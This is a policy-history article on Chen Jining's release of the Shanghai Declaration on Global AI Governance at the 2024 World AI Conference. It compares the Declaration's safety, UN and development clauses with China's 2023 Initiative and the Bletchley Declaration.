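# Chen Jining's 2024 WAIC speech and the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance

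## Before July 2024: Shanghai's AI conference and China's proposals on governance

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a five-part statement on how countries should develop and regulate artificial intelligence. Chen Jining, then the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, released it on 4 July 2024 at the opening of the city's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), where China's premier, Li Qiang, also spoke. Chinese officials had spent the previous nine months presenting their views on AI governance to other governments, and the Declaration grew out of that work.

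### Chen Jining and his office

In China, the Communist Party has its own committee at each level of government, and the Party post is the senior one. Shanghai's Party secretary outranks the mayor, who usually serves as the secretary's deputy on the municipal Party committee. Recent secretaries have sat on the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people. When Chen got the job in October 2022, the South China Morning Post noted in *Beijing mayor Chen Jining in ‘surprise’ promotion to top job in Shanghai* that it usually leads to the Politburo's Standing Committee. Xi Jinping once held the post. Li Qiang, the premier on stage in July 2024, was Chen's immediate predecessor and had run both the city and its conference.

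Chen, born in 1964, is an environmental scientist. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a doctorate at Imperial College London in 1993. He returned to Tsinghua in 1998 and became its president in 2012. Party leaders made him Party chief of the Ministry of Environmental Protection in January 2015, and he became minister a month later, according to Bo's *China's New Environmental Minister*. In 2017 he moved to Beijing's city government. China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, lists him as acting mayor until 2018 and mayor after that. None of these posts was in AI policy. Some Shanghai officials told the South China Morning Post that his appointment there surprised them because he had never worked in the city. Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua, thought he fitted Xi's preference for loyalists with professional expertise.

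On 24 November 2026 the Party's discipline commission and its state counterpart announced that they were investigating Chen Jining for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws", according to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). The announcement gave no details, according to ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026), so nothing connects the case to AI or to the conference. He is the first serving Shanghai Party chief to be investigated since Chen Liangyu in 2006, according to CNA's *China investigates Shanghai party chief Chen Jining, Xinhua says* (2026). Officials then removed posts mentioning him from the city government's websites, which makes his 2024 remarks harder to trace. On 7 December the Party's Central Committee made Zhang Guoqing Shanghai Party chief, according to Xinhua's *CPC Central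 Committee appoints Zhang Guoqing to concurrently serve as Shanghai Party chief* (2026).

### The conference and its host city

WAIC began in September 2018 as an industry event. At the opening, Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Party secretary, read out a congratulatory letter from President Xi Jinping. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter to 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2018), Xi wrote that AI was raising new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and government that countries needed to explore together. He offered to work with other countries on developing AI, keeping it secure and sharing the results. Shanghai officials were still citing that offer in June 2024.

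For its first six years, the conference was mostly about products and business. *WORLD-CLASS PLATFORM FOR AI COOPERATION AND EXCHANGE* (Yuan, 2025), an admiring history in the state-run China Daily, reports 72,000 guests in 2018. The highlights it lists include a conversation between Jack Ma of Alibaba and Elon Musk of Tesla in 2019, an online edition in 2020, and a focus on generative AI and robotics in 2023.

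In 2024 the organisers renamed the conference the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. They also changed the list of hosts, which probably shows their aims better than the new name does. The 2018 hosts were the city, two national academies and the agencies for economic planning, science and the internet. In 2024 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs headed the list, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024), and one of the ministry's directors attended the city's briefing on 20 June. Li Qiang had already promoted the conference at Davos in January. One of the three main forums covered governance, and the other two covered industrial development and scientific frontiers. The trade fair continued as before, with more than 52,000 square metres of exhibition space and over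 500 companies, including Tesla and Microsoft.

Shanghai had an industry to show its visitors. At the same briefing officials gave these figures:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies above the official size threshold | 183 | 348 |
| Scale of the AI industry | 134 billion yuan | over 380 billion yuan |

So the number of larger companies nearly doubled while the industry nearly tripled. These figures come from the conference's host city, and the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality does not define the "scale" that the yuan totals measure. Officials also counted 34 registered foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses) and 250,000 people working in the field, nearly a third of the national total.

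In 2022 Shanghai also issued the Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry, which its officials describe as the first provincial-level regulations on AI in China (Shanghai ranks as a province). The rules sort products and services by risk. According to *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), from the Shanghai news service Knews, the authorities manage high-risk products and services through a list, and rely on disclosure in advance and control afterwards for medium- and low-risk ones. Regulation is therefore light for anything off the list. Developers have to be open about a product before release, and most of the supervision comes once people are using it.

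### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China's national position on AI governance at the time of the 2024 Shanghai conference dated from 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

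The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a preamble and eleven paragraphs of non-binding principles. Many governments could easily accept most of it, including the principles that AI should benefit people, that developers should avoid discrimination and protect personal data, and that countries should set up ethical review. The passages on sovereignty, equal rights and the United Nations reflect China's own foreign policy more closely.

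China asks suppliers of AI products to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". This wording treats manipulation mainly as something outsiders do to a state, and does not clearly cover a government that uses AI to steer opinion among its own citizens. The Chinese version, the Foreign Ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is a little sharper than the English. In it, China opposes using *advantages* in AI technology for manipulation, which points at whoever is ahead in the technology, and asks suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of the other country's laws as well as comply with them.

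The passage on equal rights starts from the principle that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, may develop and use AI on equal terms. China therefore wants countries to share knowledge and release AI technology as open source. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and the passage is almost certainly about those restrictions. The principle is useful diplomatically because poorer countries with no chip industry could also support it for their own reasons.

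China addresses military AI here in a single sentence, which states that all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and using it. China doesn't propose a ban or limit, or a standard for judging what prudence would require.

The document covers safety in more detail. China calls for AI to be tested, assessed and managed according to its level of risk, an approach Shanghai had adopted a year earlier. It also says developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". English readers may not notice how much of the document concerns safety, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and the ministry's translators chose "security" or "secure" in nearly every case. In the call for AI that is more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable",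 for example, "secure" could equally have been "safe". Because of this ambiguity, readers cannot always tell whether the concern is a malfunctioning AI system, a hacker or a threat to the state.

In the last paragraph, China asks for more representation for developing countries and for help in closing the gap in their ability to use and govern AI. It also supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI. It does not say what powers this institution would have.

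### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China took part in the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint text with the European Union, according to the UK government (2023).

Most of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is similar in tone to China's Initiative, saying that AI offers great opportunities and should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". It differs in that its signatories recognised the most capable models' potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm, through either intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The latter means that a system pursues something other than what its makers wanted and they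 cannot properly correct it. The governments did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction, as the commentary *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* observed at the time.

This went further than China's own document, which calls the risks "unpredictable" and the challenges "complicated" but does not mention catastrophe. However, the Bletchley text recorded only a shared concern and a wish to cooperate, and it did not oblige China or any other signatory to test or restrict a model. *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), published in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, overstated the declaration by reporting that under it AI "poses catastrophic risk to humanity", when the governments had written only of a potential for catastrophe.

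China's delegation used the summit to press points from the Initiative. Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and the delegates asked for a larger role for developing countries. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that "like-minded countries" would be working together in some sessions and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. An analyst quoted by the Global Times called this a "small circle" against China. China would not face such exclusion as the host of a Shanghai conference with a diplomatic track, but it is a guess whether this was a reason for creating one.

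### The General Assembly resolution of 1 July 2024

In May 2024, during a visit by Xi to France, the Chinese and French governments issued a joint statement on AI and global governance. On 1 July, three days before WAIC opened, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 by consensus. China had drafted it, and it had more than 140 sponsors, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The United States backed it. In March, China had backed a US resolution, the Assembly's first on AI, as one of 123 co-sponsors. Neither resolution is binding.

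The July text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Member states resolved to narrow the AI gap between and within countries. They encouraged richer states, and developing ones that can afford it, to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". They also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and asked the Secretary-General to report, at the session beginning in September 2025, on the particular difficulties developing countries face.

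The resolution provides no new money, and the Secretary-General has to write the report within existing resources. Member states explicitly excluded military AI and added much that is missing from the Initiative, including repeated commitments to human rights and a reference to intellectual property. That wording made it easier for Western governments to join and softened the Chinese themes. Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, nonetheless used the clause on business to tell reporters that US actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. He also attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing.

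On 9 July the state outlet People's Daily Online (2024) presented the resolution and the conference as the Initiative put into practice. It said the resolution's unanimous adoption proved that exclusive blocs and "small yard, high fence" policies, a phrase for US technology controls, went against the trend of the times. The vote does not prove this, because the United States supported the resolution and still continued to restrict exports and plan the investment rule. It evidently saw no conflict between the resolution and these controls.

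Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in governing AI. In the resolution's twelfth paragraph, the General Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation, which is an old and uncontroversial formula. The broader claim that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI appeared three days later in the Declaration that Chen released.

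## 4 July 2024: what Chen Jining said and how Shanghai was presented

### The opening ceremony

The ceremony began at 10 a.m. in front of about 1,000 people. The foreign guests included Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Court; Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president who headed the New Development Bank; and Gerd Müller, director general of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries build up industry. Premier Li Qiang spoke first, followed by Müller and then Rousseff, according to UNIDO (2024). The *Special Edition* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reported that nobody as senior as a premier had attended the conference before 2024. According to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2024), Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, told the audience that the risks of AI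 were very high and the time to act was short.

The ceremony also included three announcements, though their order is unclear. Müller and Jin Zhuanglong, China's industry minister, launched a UNIDO centre for AI in manufacturing. The organisers presented Chinese AI applications, from translation to weather forecasting, under the title "AI from China benefits the world", and Chen Jining released the Declaration.

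Afterwards Li toured the exhibition hall with the foreign guests. Scientists and investors spoke at a plenary session the same day, and diplomats gathered in the afternoon for a separate forum on global governance.

### Chen's two sentences

Chen's part was hardly a speech. Concordia AI (2024), whose staff were at the ceremony, wrote that Li gave opening remarks and that Chen "announced" the Declaration. The official readout, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024), lists Chen only as attending. Wenhui Bao and Xinmin Evening News (2024), another Shanghai paper, ran long reports on the day's speakers that quoted scientists, financiers and a Silicon Valley critic, but not Chen, the city's Party secretary.

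The record of what Chen said consists of two sentences in China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), published the next day. One paraphrases him as saying that the Declaration aims at the development and security of AI, joint governance and shared benefits, and seeks the "healthy, orderly and safe development" of AI worldwide. The other quotes him directly as looking forward to a positive response from governments, scientists and industry. If the city published a longer Chinese text, it may have been removed with the posts that officials took down in late 2026.

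The quotation nearly repeats the last paragraph of the Declaration in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024).

| | Chen, as quoted by China Daily | Closing paragraph of the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | "the positive response" | "positive responses" |
| From whom | "governments, the scientific and technological community, the industry and all parties involved" | "governments, sci-tech communities, industrial communities and other stakeholders around the world" |
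| Purpose | "promote AI to benefit mankind" | "promote the healthy development of AI, ensure AI safety", and use AI to strengthen humanity's common future |

Chen's version of the appeal doesn't mention safety, but no conclusion can be drawn from the omission, because his other sentence covers safety and a journalist may have shortened the quotation.

China Daily printed the appeal again a week later in slightly different English, in *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), so small differences in wording may come from the translators.

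The paraphrased sentence isn't distinctively Chen's either. In the later article, China Daily used almost the same sentence, in its own voice, to describe the Declaration. The Shanghai office of UNIDO (2024) also wrote of "healthy, orderly, and safe development" in its notice of 4 July, without mentioning Chen. They were probably all working from one official summary.

Chen's remarks reveal very little about his own views, because a Chinese official of his rank normally keeps to an agreed text on such an occasion, and the premier was there. They show that he presented the document in public, for which his office made him an obvious choice, but not whether he helped to write it or how seriously he took the risks of AI. His other reported engagements that week don't clarify either point. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap*, he met the heads of two drug companies on 2 July and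 talked about medical research, while the mayor, Gong Zheng, received Müller and the head of the chip-design company Synopsys on 5 July.

### Li Qiang's three suggestions

Li's speech contained much more policy. He cited Xi's 2018 letter to the conference, the Global AI Governance Initiative and the General Assembly resolution from three days earlier, and then made three suggestions to other countries.

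He first proposed that countries cooperate more closely on innovation by doing joint research, letting data cross borders, trading equipment freely, connecting their facilities and keeping supply chains stable. Like the Initiative's passage on supply chains, the call for free trade in equipment was probably aimed at American chip controls.

His second suggestion was to share the benefits of AI. He called for an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment" and for help for developing countries to build capacity. He also wanted networks, computing power and data to become more widely available, and AI services to be cheap and simple for small businesses and the public.

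The third concerned governance. Li wanted countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and to set up an "international mechanism with universal participation". This was meant to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and in line with human interests and values. In the ministry's summary, he did not say what powers the mechanism would have or whether it would be part of the UN.

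Chen's two sentences mention neither capacity-building nor an international mechanism. Li's statements covered both most fully of those reported from the ceremony, and they should be attributed to him rather than to Chen, who released the Declaration on the same stage. At the governance forum, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, spoke more sharply than either man. He opposed attempts to monopolise AI resources, dictate rules unilaterally or form exclusive alliances, according to Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024).

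### The UNIDO centre

The manufacturing centre was the ceremony's most concrete offer to developing countries. UNIDO had founded a Global Alliance on AI for Industry and Manufacturing at the previous year's conference. The new Centre of Excellence would give the alliance a base at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, with support from China's industry ministry and the city government.

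It was set up to collect good practice in industrial AI, much of it Chinese, and pass it on to the Global South along with the technology. Müller said at the ceremony that the gap in AI between rich and poor countries was widening. He offered UNIDO as an "implementation partner" for the General Assembly resolution, so that the least developed countries in particular would benefit. He called China "a superpower in industrialization, digitalization, and a leader in Artificial Intelligence", and promised that UNIDO would remain a voice for the Global South in debates on AI governance.

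Through the centre, UNIDO got a partner with factories and money, and China got a UN agency to vouch for its claim to be helping poorer countries. The launch announcements gave no budget, timetable or number of countries to be reached, so they are evidence only of an intention. In its report on 2024, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission listed the conference and work on the centre among its steps to speed up the growth of the AI industry, so for the city, at least, the centre was industrial policy as well as aid.

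### Who issued the Declaration

Accounts of the Declaration differ on whose document it was. The foreign ministry wrote that "the conference" issued it. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) reported that the event "adopted" it, which suggests that the delegates agreed to it, but the same newspaper's article on Chen said the city released it. The business news service Yicai also said the city released it, and called it Shanghai's own declaration in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024). Xinhua treated it as a statement by China. *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024), in the city's English-language newspaper, described it as "representing China's stance".

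The Shanghai Declaration uses the language of an agreement ("we agree", "we decide") without identifying who "we" are. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it doesn't name its signatories, and none of these reports mentions a vote or names a foreign government that joined.

Most likely, the Chinese hosts wrote the Declaration and the foreign ministry approved it. The ministry headed the list of hosts and put an English version on its own website, as the technology magazine New Atlas noted. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, also saw its purpose as extending and carrying out the principles of China's 2023 Initiative. Foreign guests heard the Declaration, and some praised Chinese proposals that day, but their presence did not commit their governments to it.

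### A diplomatic venue and an industrial centre

Shanghai co-hosted the conference with eight other bodies: the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and industry, the national planning commission, the internet regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. Their backing supported Wenhui Bao's description of the conference as a high-level "council chamber" for global AI governance. Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry had promised an open and inclusive platform when he introduced the programme in June, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024).

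Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the municipal government and far junior to Chen, made the most specific promise about safety from a city official. He told Concordia AI's forum on 5 July, the day after Chen's appearance, that Shanghai meant to take a leading role in AI safety. He spoke of testing large models, setting up regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and supporting safety researchers. He cited the Bletchley Declaration alongside China's Initiative.

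Wenhui Bao reported on 7 July that several companies had received Shanghai's first permits to run demonstration services with no driver in the car on the conference's opening day, and that one of them, Xiaoma Yixing, had announced robotaxi rides on 205 kilometres of routes in the Pudong district. Pudong also opened a cluster for companies that build specialised AI models. Xuhui, across the river, already had a similar cluster with more than 80 firms.

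Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) reported over 1,300 prominent guests from more than 50 countries, over 300,000 visitors, and 24 major industrial projects worth more than 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion). The city also expected 15 billion yuan in purchases from buyers at the fair. These are the host's own totals. The signed projects are promises to spend, and companies may have agreed to some of them well before July and waited to sign them at the conference.

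City officials evidently saw no tension between developing Shanghai's AI industry and promoting AI governance. Officials in a city with hundreds of AI companies can claim to know what they are regulating, and a reputation for careful governance may attract foreign partners. But Shanghai also had a large commercial interest in rules that left room for growth. Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institute for International Studies, told Yicai that the Declaration put developing the industry before security, which he considered rare among AI initiatives.

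### Zhou Bowen on spending for safety

Some of the bluntest criticism of the industry came from Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who told the plenary session on 4 July that AI was developing with a limp. He said capability was growing exponentially, while safety methods were scattered and usually came after the fact. China Daily quoted him on 11 July as saying that "only 1 percent of investment" went to AI security.

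Wenhui Bao instead reported that 99 percent of *computing power* went to improving performance and less than 1 percent to safety. That version is probably correct. In Xinmin Evening News's account, Zhou said safety work lagged behind capability work in talent, commercial incentives and computing power. In China Daily's English, safety investment lags behind investment in "talent density, commercial motivation and computing power", which makes little sense and looks like a translator's mistake. The number is rough in either version. The newspapers gave no source for it and did not explain what counts as safety. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, for example, could count as either safety or performance work.

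Zhou's remedy was a "45-degree law". On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, development should roughly follow the diagonal, though it can stray for a while. A long stretch below the line means that safety has fallen behind, and a long stretch above it means that caution is holding back useful technology. Wenhui Bao's reporters thought this somewhat idealistic. The law is also hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on the scale chosen for each axis. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by Zhou and his colleagues that December, made the law its guiding principle.

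Other speakers were more willing to name a target. At the forum on 5 July, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, proposed devoting 10 percent of AI research and development to safety. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported devoting one third.

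## What the Declaration says on safety, cooperation, the United Nations and developing countries

The English version from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office is about a thousand words long and has a preamble and five parts. The part on developing AI comes first and is the longest, with seven paragraphs. The part on safety has five paragraphs and the part on governance has three. In the last two parts, which are brief, the drafters promise to consult the public, teach people about AI, and use it in health care, education, elderly care and environmental protection.

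Much of part one resembles an industrial plan. The Declaration calls for more research, more trained specialists, and more AI in factories, logistics and mines. It supports the "free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law", a condition that lets any government keep its own restrictions. It also undertakes to "closely watch and mitigate" the effect of AI on jobs, which China's 2023 Initiative does not mention.

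### The safety clauses

Part two of the Declaration first commits to promoting data protection rules, ensuring that personal information is used lawfully, and making different countries' policies "interoperable". This would presumably let a company working in two countries follow both sets of rules with one system.

The next paragraph contains most of the Declaration's content on regulation. It calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the Initiative. The Chinese text of the Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the terms 可审核 (open to audit), 可监督 (open to supervision) and 可追溯 (traceable). Neither document defines them. Presumably an auditor should be able to examine how a developer built a system, a supervisor to watch it in use, and an investigator to trace a harmful output to its cause. Tracing is hard with large language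 models because developers often can't tell which training data led to an answer.

The Declaration encourages countries to set up testing "based on AI risk levels" and ethical review of research. A system that chooses patients for surgery, for example, might need more thorough testing than a spam filter. But each country is to do this "in light of" its own conditions, so a product tested strictly in one country could go untested in another. China already had trial rules on ethical review. In People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), Zhang Xin, a law scholar in Beijing, called them a landmark. The Declaration also encourages "self-discipline norms" that companies would write and enforce themselves.

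Only one phrase in the Declaration puts people in charge of AI, "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision", and it applies only to using AI to prevent AI risks, for instance with a program that screens another model's output. In the Initiative, China had asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a request that covers every system. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traced that wording to a 2021 document from a science ministry committee, and thought the Initiative had made it a principle endorsed by the top leadership. The Declaration, issued nine months after the Initiative, omits both that wording and the Initiative's request that developers make AI easier to explain and predict.

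The Declaration keeps the word "controllability", in the preamble and again in part three, but does not define it, leaving it vaguer than the sentence that was removed. Senior Party leaders had used the word for years in a stock phrase about AI being safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judged from the context that they were mostly thinking of national security and sovereign control over the technology.

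The rest of part two mostly concerns misuse of AI by hackers, terrorists, organised criminals and thieves of personal data. The Declaration also records a decision to "jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and spread disinformation. Unlike the Initiative, it does not link this to interference in other countries, so in principle the clause also covers a government that manipulates its own citizens. However, countries are to act within "international and domestic legal frameworks", which leaves each state's law to define disinformation. A government that treats criticism as false rumour could cite the clause in its defence.

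The Declaration uses "resolve" for improving cybersecurity and "decide" for fighting disinformation, but the milder "encourage" for getting countries to test AI systems. A translator may have varied the verbs for style, so they are weak evidence of priorities.

### What *anquan* does to the meaning

Part two is headed "Maintaining AI safety". The Chinese word *anquan* can equally mean "safety" or "security", so an English reader may expect more from the heading than a Chinese reader would. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language news site, puts human control over AI under safety, and cyberattacks and harmful content under security. One Chinese standard uses "security" in its own English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" for the same word through most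 of the text.

In English, the Declaration sounds closer to Western AI safety than the Initiative does, but there is no clear change in the Chinese, and probably only the translation changed between 2023 and 2024. The Initiative calls for AI to be more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while the Declaration has "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The Chinese for the Initiative's list is 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性. The same four terms appear in the Chinese text of the 2025 Action Plan, a later document from the Shanghai conference, where the official translators rendered 安全性 as "safety".

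In Chinese regulation, *anquan* covers a wide range of risks. One standard for generative AI lists more than 30, which according to CSET range from algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information to the handling of questions about China's political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined a later set of standards with 31 risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. In sample questions sold as a supplement, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. The article concludes that political security comes first for Chinese regulators.

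That is a fair reading of the rules for chatbots, but not of all Chinese policy. Sheehan points out that a major Party document of July 2024 called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety, alongside food, drugs and biosafety, and dealt with online content elsewhere. The Declaration doesn't mention political content. Still, two governments could endorse its clause on testing and test for different things, one for help with making a pathogen and the other for remarks about Taiwan.

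### Risks the Declaration leaves out

The Declaration does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) or military use. The two earlier texts each covered some of these subjects.

| | Initiative, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Not mentioned | "serious, even catastrophic" | Not mentioned |
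| Control of AI systems | AI "always remains under human control" | "unintended issues of control" | "controllability"; human supervision when using AI against AI risks |
| Frontier models | Not mentioned | Main subject | Not mentioned |
| Military use | One sentence urging prudence | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

At Bletchley, governments including China's also agreed that the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, according to the UK government's text. The Shanghai Declaration gives those developers no duties beyond those it gives everyone else. On military AI, it is weaker than China's Initiative but no weaker than the Bletchley Declaration.

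The omissions can't be due to ignorance of the risks. On the day the Declaration was released, a forum discussed how to govern frontier AI and prevent the "extreme risks" it might bring, according to Wenhui Bao. Speakers at the conference disagreed about the urgency. Gao Wen, who heads a major state laboratory, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, while the computer scientist Andrew Yao wanted research to shift quickly towards safety. Even Xinhua's *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (2024), a commentary promoting the Declaration, quotes the Tsinghua University scholar Xue Lan on loss of control. He warned of a conflict between silicon-based and carbon-based life that could threaten human survival.

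This is a guess, but the drafters may have left out extreme risks because they wanted a text that governments with little AI of their own would find useful, and thought such risks would distract from it. But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a later Chinese plan for technical standards.

### The United Nations and developing countries

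Part three of the Declaration advocates a governance mechanism "of a global scope" and supports the UN as its "main channel" (主渠道). A main channel need not be the only one, so a country could accept the clause and still attend summits like Bletchley. The Initiative was more specific in one respect, since it supported UN discussions on an international *institution* (机构) to govern AI, while the Declaration calls for a *mechanism* (机制), which could be as little as a regular meeting.

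China has an obvious interest in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and can often count on developing countries in the General Assembly. Roberts (2024), in *China’s ambitions for global AI governance*, points out that Western states led most of the earlier work on AI principles, in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, and sometimes meant to exclude China. He grants that the UN is inclusive and legitimate, but thinks it can't handle many of the problems because it is too gridlocked and AI is too technical. He also notes that China refused to sign a text at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which may show reluctance to join efforts that neither it nor the UN leads. Making the UN the "main channel" would be a poor choice if it came to rule out work elsewhere.

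The Declaration calls for developing countries to have more "representation and voice", and welcomes cooperation between richer and poorer countries and among poorer ones. It doesn't propose seats, votes or a quota. It also says every country should have "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" when it develops or uses AI. Taken literally, equal rules would bar a government from selling a chip to one country while refusing it to another.

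These rights belong to countries. The Declaration protects individuals' personal data and promises public consultation, but unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it does not mention human rights. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* similarly criticizes China's international proposals in general for prioritizing states and making few commitments to individuals.

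The Declaration says suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the receiving country and respect its "economic and social systems, religious and cultural traditions and values". The Initiative had no equivalent for religion and culture. This clause is one of the more attractive ones for a small country that imports all its AI. It also suits China, since an American company offering a chatbot there would have to accept Chinese censorship. Chinese exporters would have obligations too. When China Media Project asked models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, both gave stock replies about the Chinese government's work for ethnic groups. A customer abroad might reasonably feel that the suppliers were respecting China's values rather than the customer's.

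The Declaration is partly about helping poorer countries. Its English text refers to training, technology transfer and "South-South cooperation", but does not use the terms "capacity-building" or "Global South". The Bletchley Declaration and the General Assembly's resolution of 1 July both use "capacity building". New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024), an early summary of the Shanghai Declaration for general readers, quotes the Chinese diplomat Dai Bing praising "this document" for promoting capacity building, but he was almost certainly talking about the resolution.

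### "Avoid technical barriers"

Part one of the Declaration promises to "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure, avoid technical barriers". In trade policy, a technical barrier is usually a product standard or testing rule that keeps foreign goods out, and the clause could mean only that. But just before citing the clause, Xinhua's commentary says China firmly opposes "small yard, high fence" policies and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral sanctions to hold back development. It therefore treats the clause as part of China's case against American technology controls. The Declaration's wording is milder than that of the Initiative, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Governments friendly to Washington could accept the softer wording, and Chinese officials could still use it against Washington.

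The security case for such controls is serious because the same advanced chips can train a medical model, a tool for breaking into networks or a system for choosing military targets, and the seller can rarely check how they are used after delivery. A government that fears a rival's armed forces may withhold the chips, even though doing so also hurts hospitals and universities. The United States cited China's military modernisation as a reason for its 2022 controls. The Declaration does little to reassure such a government, because it has no clause on military AI and no provision for inspecting how buyers use the technology.

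The Declaration doesn't help to determine whether the controls do more good than harm. It contains no exception for security, but China makes one in practice. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre, reports that the Chinese government told ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms not to buy chips from the American company Nvidia because of alleged security and remote-access concerns. The Chinese and American governments evidently both accept that security can justify a barrier, but they disagree about when it does.

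### A country without computing power

Suppose a country has good agricultural scientists but no data centre with modern AI chips, and the scientists want to train a model that recognises crop diseases from photographs. The country could not claim computing time under any of the clauses that seem to help, which cover "fair distribution of AI infrastructure", exchanges of "global AI research resources", platforms for technology transfer, and training for specialists. The Declaration does not specify a provider, a price or a quantity.

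It is also unclear what a fair distribution would be, because the text fits three different readings. Say the country has 1 percent of the world's people and 0.1 percent of its economic output, and the world has a million AI chips. The country would get 10,000 chips if they were shared by population and 1,000 if they were shared by output. If fairness only means that nobody stops the country from buying chips, it would get what it can afford, which may be none.

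The Declaration does not specify how much computing power the country had in July 2024, who would provide more, how much, or by when, and it does not provide for anyone to publish the results. An observer therefore could not check whether anyone had kept the promise. If a Chinese company built a data centre there in 2027, officials could call it implementation, even though the Declaration had not committed anyone to building one.

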